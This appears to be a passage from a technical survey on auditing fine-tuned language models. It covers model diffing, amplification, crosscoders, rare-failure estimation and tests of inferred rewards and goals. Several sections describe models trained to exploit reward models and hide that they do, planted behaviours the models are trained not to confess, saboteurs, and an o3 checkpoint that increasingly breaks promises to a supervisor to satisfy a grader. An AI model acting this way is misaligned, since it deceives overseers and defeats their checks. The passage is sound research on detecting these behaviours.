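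Sampling whole answers from $\pi_\alpha$ is impractical, so Liu and colleagues work token by token, with the same formula that Aranguri and McGrath later used. This gives a different distribution. At each step, the amplified token probabilities must add up to one, so the code divides them by a total $Z_t$, which depends on the text so far. Over a whole answer, the result is

$$\hat\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^{1+\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}$$

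The correct formula divides every answer by the same constant, but here the divisor differs between answers except in special cases. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same for a single model whose probabilities are raised to a power.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Sorry" or "Sure", and what follows "Sure" is either harmful or harmless. Fine-tuning made "Sure" less common overall but made harm much more common after it:

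| Answer | Reference | Trained | Whole answers, $\alpha = 3$ | Token by token, $\alpha = 3$ | Token by token, $\alpha = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 50% | 60% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 98.3% |
| Sure, harmful | 0.5% | 4% | 94.6% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Sure, harmless | 49.5% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning made the harmful answer eight times as likely, a larger increase than for any other answer, so amplifying whole answers makes it dominate. Amplifying token by token instead makes "Sure" even less likely as the first token, because fine-tuning had already lowered its probability. The harmful answer is almost certain after "Sure", but the model rarely begins with "Sure". At $\alpha = 9$, harmful answers are rarer than without amplification.

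*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a related effect in a single model. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers favours openings that lead to a few very likely continuations, while sharpening each token's distribution favours openings with many less likely ones. An auditor who amplifies a model and sees no harm should therefore try several values of $\alpha$, and perhaps force some opening words.

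Liu and colleagues tested how much the approximation affects average behaviour. They trained a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$, then compared token-by-token amplification with models retrained at other penalty weights. The two approaches produced similar average rewards and summary lengths. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a learned reward model, they also had similar win rates, even at a tenth of the original penalty. These averages give some support for using the approximation to choose $\beta$, but they are little evidence about rare answers like the harmful one above.

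Strong amplification also magnified flaws in the reward. At $\lambda = 5$, a PaLM 2 model trained not to invent facts when rewriting arguments began to copy them word for word and add fragments of gibberish. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixing to image generators and reports the most stable results for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where the mixing blends the two models instead of going beyond the trained one.

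### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Amplification overstates how common a failure is, but it can be the first step in estimating the true rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) considers fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer. In its main example, developers train Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes with a function that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and fine-tuned models will usually both produce no failures, so a developer can't tell whether the training helped.

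The researchers reverse the fine-tuning instead of extending it. They define $d$ as the original model's log-probability of a token minus the fine-tuned model's, add $a \cdot d$ to the original model's log-probabilities, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting $a = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $a = 0$ gives the original, and positive values give a model in which the failure should be more common. Over a range of $a$, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in $a$, so they measure the rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rarer.

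One batch of answers is enough to find the slope, because the slope of the log failure rate equals the average, over failing answers, of

$$G(y) = \sum_t \Big(d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}[d]\Big)$$

where the expectation is over the tokens that the amplified model might have written at that position. $G$ measures how quickly the log-probability of a given answer changes as $a$ increases, and both models' token probabilities are already available from sampling.

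In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at $a = 4.5$. The fine-tuned model lies 5.5 steps back, so if the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three, so the starting point shouldn't be too far from the fine-tuned model. It can't be too close to saturation either, because the line bends as the failure rate approaches 100%. Reichherzer and colleagues choose the starting point by measuring how the KL divergence from the original model changes with $a$, which doesn't require judging any answers.

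Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of attempts. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, both for short expressions and for whole functions from a security benchmark. The worst two estimates were about an eighth of the true rate and five times it.

Importance sampling gave a second estimate from the same answers. It doesn't assume a straight line, but it can't count kinds of failure that the amplified model never produces. On one function, none of the target model's known failing programs appeared in the amplified batch, and the importance-sampling estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high, but it came from programs other than those known failures, so some of that accuracy was probably luck.

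The method doesn't need the optimality assumption and doesn't infer a reward. Its scope is narrower than that of the original amplification experiments because the auditor must already know what counts as a failure. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Concepts that seem to belong to one model

Other methods compare the models' internal activations. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, which Beigi and colleagues used on a fitted reward, to two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. For each piece of text, the crosscoder gives every feature $j$ (they call it a latent) a single strength $f_j$ shared by both models. Each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature, and adding up the strengths times the directions should reproduce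 that model's activations:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model and not in the chat model, it looks like a concept that fine-tuning added. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

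A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues call features above 0.9 "chat-only".

Many of these features are artefacts of how researchers train the dictionary. To make it use few features at a time, they usually include an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its two directions. This penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activations and the dictionary reproduces it with length $c$. With a penalty weight of 1, training minimises $(a - c)^2 + c$. The best $c$ is $a - 0.5$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.5. If the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the dictionary gives it lengths of 0.5 and 0. Its $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then 1, as if the concept were absent from the base model, when the true value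 is 0.8.

The dictionary can also split a shared concept in two. One feature with a direction in each model incurs the same L1 penalty as a pair of features, one for each model. The training objective therefore doesn't favor either, and the crosscoder may represent the shared concept as one that vanished and another that appeared. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

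Both errors can be detected by finding the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best explains the base model's activations, then dividing it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. Repeating the calculation separately on the part of the activations the dictionary reproduced and the part it missed shows which error occurred.

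Crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version found 3,176 features that counted as chat-only, but many of them were also present in the base model. A different training rule, BatchTopK, removed most of these errors. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize the length of their vectors. Two features for one concept would take up two of those places, so training favors a single feature shared by both models. The chat-only features found with BatchTopK included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid the same errors.

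Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report that standard crosscoders can also miss changes when fine-tuning affects only a narrow range of behaviour. Their method, *Delta-Crosscoder*, adds a loss that favours directions that differ between the models. On ten test models, it isolated features that caused the trained behaviours and did about as well as methods that don't use a dictionary.

A convincing label doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Changing a feature and observing what the model does gives better evidence. But a feature that causes refusals shows how the trained model refuses, not which objective it was trained on, because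 developers could have produced it by rewarding refusals or by training on examples of them.

### Differences at the start of unrelated text

A much simpler comparison of activations can reveal a surprising amount. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run both models on 10,000 random web texts and subtract the reference model's middle-layer activations from the trained model's. They then average the differences across texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel, leaving what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

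They interpret the average difference by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and recording which words it produces. They also add it to the trained model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the training data. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

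The researchers tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word, and some had been trained on bad advice. One had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mention cats. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
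|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, but this method, too, mostly reveals topics. For the baking models, a grade of 2 required only identifying the topic. Higher grades required specific false facts, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees, and the agent earned a 4 for fewer than a third of the models.

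The researchers think the traces come from overfitting. When every training document concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its predictions towards cakes, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding component from the reference model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the training documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear.

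Mixing other text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably, and when there were equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade stayed below 2 in every case. This also made Llama 3.2 1B less likely to learn the false facts, but the effect was smaller for the other models.

Interpretability methods are often tested on models fine-tuned on a single odd behaviour. The researchers warn that these models may therefore be much easier to diagnose than a commercial model, whose training covers thousands of subjects. They found little or no trace when they examined ordinary chat training. High detection rates on narrowly trained models therefore don't carry over to commercial ones, and the same caution applies to the unmixed models in the Diff Mining and Delta-Crosscoder experiments.

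### Choosing a method

An auditor who can only read the models' answers can still compare them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model reading both models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences in more abstract terms. The other methods need more access, and the resources they require vary considerably.

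| Method | Access needed to both models | Main cost | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the outputs | Answers only | Generating and reading many answers | A behaviour is absent, when it was too rare to appear |
| Diff Mining | All next-token logits | One pass over about 1,000 short texts | Training rewarded a subject that was merely in the data |
| Logit-diff amplification | All next-token logits while generating | Running two models for every token, and judging the answers | The amplified rate is the real rate |
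| Rare-failure estimation | The same, and a test for the failure | An unjudged scan, and about 1,000 judged answers | A rate is negligible, when amplification produced the wrong kind of failure |
| Activation differences | Internal activations | A pass over the start of 10,000 texts, and then some steering | Nothing important changed, because broad training left no trace |
| Crosscoder | Internal activations | Training a large dictionary | Fine-tuning created a concept that the base model already had |

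Kocher and colleagues recommend starting with Diff Mining, which is sensible because it examines only 30,000 positions. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens just to check their crosscoder's features.

With every method, the result depends on which models are compared. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors are looking for. Such comparisons also pick up everything the model learned about holding a conversation. The narrowly trained models are an exception, since the agent identified their false facts about as well when the comparison included all of their chat training. For a model with a subtler fault, an auditor should again compare the checkpoints from just before and just after a single training stage.

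## Testing an inferred objective and deciding what may be claimed

Suppose an auditor has compared an assistant with its reference model and concluded that its objective is to flatter users. This conclusion could mean any of three things:

- The trained model favours flattering answers more than the reference model does.
- The developers trained it with a reward that gave flattering answers higher scores.
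- The model will try to please people in situations unlike those in training.

These are claims about the model's behaviour, its training and its goals. Evidence is much easier to get for the claim about behaviour than for the claim about goals.

### Testing a claim about behaviour

An auditor can test whether the model favours flattery without assuming that it is optimal. Using prompts other than those that raised the suspicion, they can measure how often each model flatters, or compare the log ratios of flattering and plain answers. They should also try several wordings, since log ratios can depend on phrasing. Any reward the auditor has inferred should predict which of two new answers gained more probability relative to the reference model.

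An inferred reward's predictive accuracy means little without a baseline. Suppose the reward predicts 160 of 200 held-out pairs correctly, while a rule that always picks the longer answer gets 156. The reward then gets only four more pairs right than a much simpler rule. Other useful baselines are a language model that reads a sample of answers and guesses, and each model's log-probability alone, which did nearly as well as the ratio in Oh and colleagues' tests.

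*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this kind of comparison. It uses 720 copies of a small model, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. A language model is given ten decisions and writes down its guess at the rule, which another language model applies to 90 new cases. In some runs, the first language model is also given the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

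Asking the fine-tuned models for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool when they had learned to explain their decisions truthfully. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can raise the best achievable accuracy. The increase is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the decision on a new case, beyond the ten decisions and any explanation. If an auditor fits a reward only to sampled answers, the reward adds no information beyond those answers, so $I = 0$. The reward can still make the evidence easier to use, but an ideal predictor would do just as well with the answers alone. Log ratios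 can add information because they come from the models' probabilities, which a limited sample doesn't fully reveal.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on behaviours nobody had planted. Its automated system looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

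### Testing a claim about training

The best evidence about the training reward is the training record. An auditor without access to it can train a copy of the reference model on the inferred reward and compare the result with the original trained model on held-out prompts.

Similar average scores don't establish that a model retrained on the inferred reward matches the original. Beigi and colleagues' retrained model nearly matched the original's reward but reduced the divergence from it by only about half. Repeating the retraining with a different random seed helps show how much models trained on the same reward differ by chance. If the two retrained models differ from each other about as much as they differ from the original, chance could explain the mismatch. If they are much closer to each other than to the original, the inferred reward or the training procedure is probably wrong.

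Even a perfect match doesn't show that the developers used the inferred reward. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering reply and a blunt reply a probability of 0.5 each, and developers fine-tune it on example answers that are flattering 80% of the time. If this training works exactly, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, an auditor infers that the flattering reply's reward is higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Training a fresh copy of the reference model to the exact solution for that reward gives 0.8 and 0.2 again, although the developers never used a reward. Any model can pass this test, because it is the exact solution for its own implicit reward.

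Retraining is more informative when the auditor commits in advance to a simple reward, such as one point for flattery, and also tries rivals, such as a reward for length. If the flattery reward reproduces the trained model's behaviour and the length reward doesn't, that is evidence against length. It doesn't rule out rewards the auditor never tried, or the possibility that the model learned to flatter from example answers that happened to be flattering. A failed match isn't decisive, because the auditor may have used the wrong penalty weight or stopped training at the wrong step.

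The fresh copy must also learn from the reward alone, because fine-tuning it on the original model's answers may pass on that model's preferences directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) began with models that tended to answer opinion surveys as one social group would. They fine-tuned smaller models on these models' answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The smaller models acquired the same leanings, though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

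### Auditing models with planted objectives

An auditor can't tell from a single audit how often a method gets the answer right. To measure that, researchers plant an objective or a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

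Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play repeatedly. Under realistic conditions the agent won 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so both rates may be too optimistic.

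Winning the game requires finding the aim behind many separate habits, which is harder than finding the habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They attached these weights to a replica of Marks and colleagues' model that had 52 habits of exploiting reward models. The replica admitted to 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without the extra weights, but it never mentioned the aim of scoring well with reward models. (In a similar model, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the planted beliefs.)

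Finding this aim would still not test the optimality assumption, because the replica's makers installed the aim with invented documents and example conversations. They then used DPO to stop the model from revealing it. To test a method that infers training rewards, researchers should plant a reward in the training code, as Beigi and colleagues did with their five known reward models.

AuditBench applies the approach of Marks and colleagues to a wider range of behaviours. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and all trained not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model, makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

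| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
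| Making the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter, tested by Shenoy and colleagues | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues give 53% as the next-best result after their own, but AuditBench reports 58.0%, which would reduce their lead to one percentage point. When no second model wrote the prompts, supplying the first words of a reply, writing user messages and continuing plain text worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used these tools badly. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty made them claim faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

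The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

Damage from fine-tuning can also affect the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules, using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, and restored much of the models' lost ability to hold a conversation and reason naturally. They then tested the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. The lens's recovery of the rules improved most in the models whose general abilities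 had improved most. A tool may therefore fail on a test model because careless fine-tuning damaged the model.

*Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether gains in auditing games carry over to natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method in both settings. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer updated weights to learn to show it widely than a model that doesn't. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour.

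An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the weights, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level produced by full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0%. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, but the researchers had first selected models that clearly showed their behaviour. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. It can support a suspicion about how a model behaves, but it doesn't show the cause.

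An audit should also clear benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent examine five models without knowing which were harmful. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

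### From reward to goal

Suppose the auditor has the training code and knows that it rewarded answers users rated highly. The auditor might conclude that the model's objective is to get high ratings. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this inference. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, if it had to choose between reward and completing the task, would reliably choose reward. It argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

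His main argument is that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens computations that are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button. It may even have a motive to avoid pressing the button, since doing so could make it care less about tidying.

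To the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, Turner replies that training selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that primarily pursue fitness.

Theorems also show that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to the optimal policy. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in practice, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The conditions don't hold for language models either, because training scores only the answers they sample.

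The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply in which the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His argument is most convincing for systems that plan, since they choose actions by searching for those with high predicted reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly, although the essay suggests that its main lessons apply more widely.

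Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument. His robot began with no thoughts about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts from the beginning. Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed this case. He also considers training on a wide range of tasks, where every task might strengthen thoughts about reward while only mazes strengthen thoughts about mazes. He answers that such training still selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. This does not settle which motive a given model will learn, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

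### Testing a claim about goals

To find out which goal a model has, researchers need to test it in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Someone who read the exact reward in the training code and assumed it was the agent's goal would have been wrong.

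An agent can also fail in a new setting because it can't act capably there. To rule this out, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on a proxy goal as well as the true one. In one of its environments, the true goal was to find cheese, which was usually in a corner of a maze during training but elsewhere during testing. Reaching the corner was the proxy goal and was never used as a reward. Agents that did badly on the true goal still pursued the proxy capably.

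With language models, researchers can change what the model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader that scores the model's work prefers one style of code and the developer's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and $R_2$ is the rate at which the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

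$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader. The documents need to put the grader's wishes in conflict with other people's, because a model that learns only what the grader wants may act as if everyone else wants the same.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please one of the grader, the user or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They blame that model's training, noting that the model they started from already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it also means that a positive score doesn't always identify what researchers trained a model to please.

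They then studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. One task forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding. For this task, some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, while others described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
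|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. Preferences about coding style also shifted towards the grader during the run when averaged over 14 evaluations, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

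This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader wants. It counts against the idea that training strengthens only thoughts about the task, but it doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Nobody offered the model reward for leaving the task undone, and the measure doesn't distinguish between wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else.

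### Preferences outside the training questions

A learned preference can also weaken on questions that training didn't cover. In the study that found leanings passing between models, Liu and colleagues first trained three base models on survey questions that two social groups usually answer differently. They varied, from 0 to 100%, the share of training examples that gave one group's answer. They then measured how often each model gave that group's answer, counting only answers that matched one group or the other.

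On reworded training questions, the models favoured the majority view more strongly than the training data did, whether the final training stage was supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO. On questions that training hadn't covered, their preference shifted in the same direction but by less, and it levelled off when the share of training data favouring a view was below 30% or above 70%. An auditor who measured the preference only on covered questions would therefore overestimate its strength on other questions.

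A model can learn a strong preference from nearly balanced training data. Suppose 60% of the preference labels for a question favour one answer, the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's exact solution then gives the favoured answer odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. An auditor might infer from these odds that the developers wanted the model to take a side, even though the labels were split 60 to 40.

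Models with the same preference can also differ in how easily it changes. Liu and colleagues compared models that mostly gave Democratic voters' answers after two stages of training, then partly undid the second stage by scaling down its changes to the weights. Models that had favoured Republican answers after the first stage switched on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Those that had favoured Democratic answers from the start switched on 1%. A claim about what a model will do after further training therefore needs to be tested by changing the weights as well as by asking new questions.

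| Claim | Checks that must pass | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours these answers more than its reference model does | The difference appears on prompts chosen in advance and in several wordings. A claim that an inferred reward explains it must also beat simple baselines such as length. | New prompts show no difference or the opposite one, or the difference depends on a particular wording |
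| The developers used this reward in training | The training record contains the reward, and the checkpoints come from just before and after that stage. Without the record, held-out predictions and retraining can show only that the reward is a good candidate. | The record shows a different reward or none. A failed retraining counts against the reward only if the method, penalty weight and number of steps were right. |
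| The model will pursue this goal in new situations | The model remains capable and follows the goal where rival goals would lead to different behaviour. Its choices change as the goal predicts when its beliefs change, across several kinds of task. | The model remains capable but follows a rival goal, or its choices don't change when the goal requires it |
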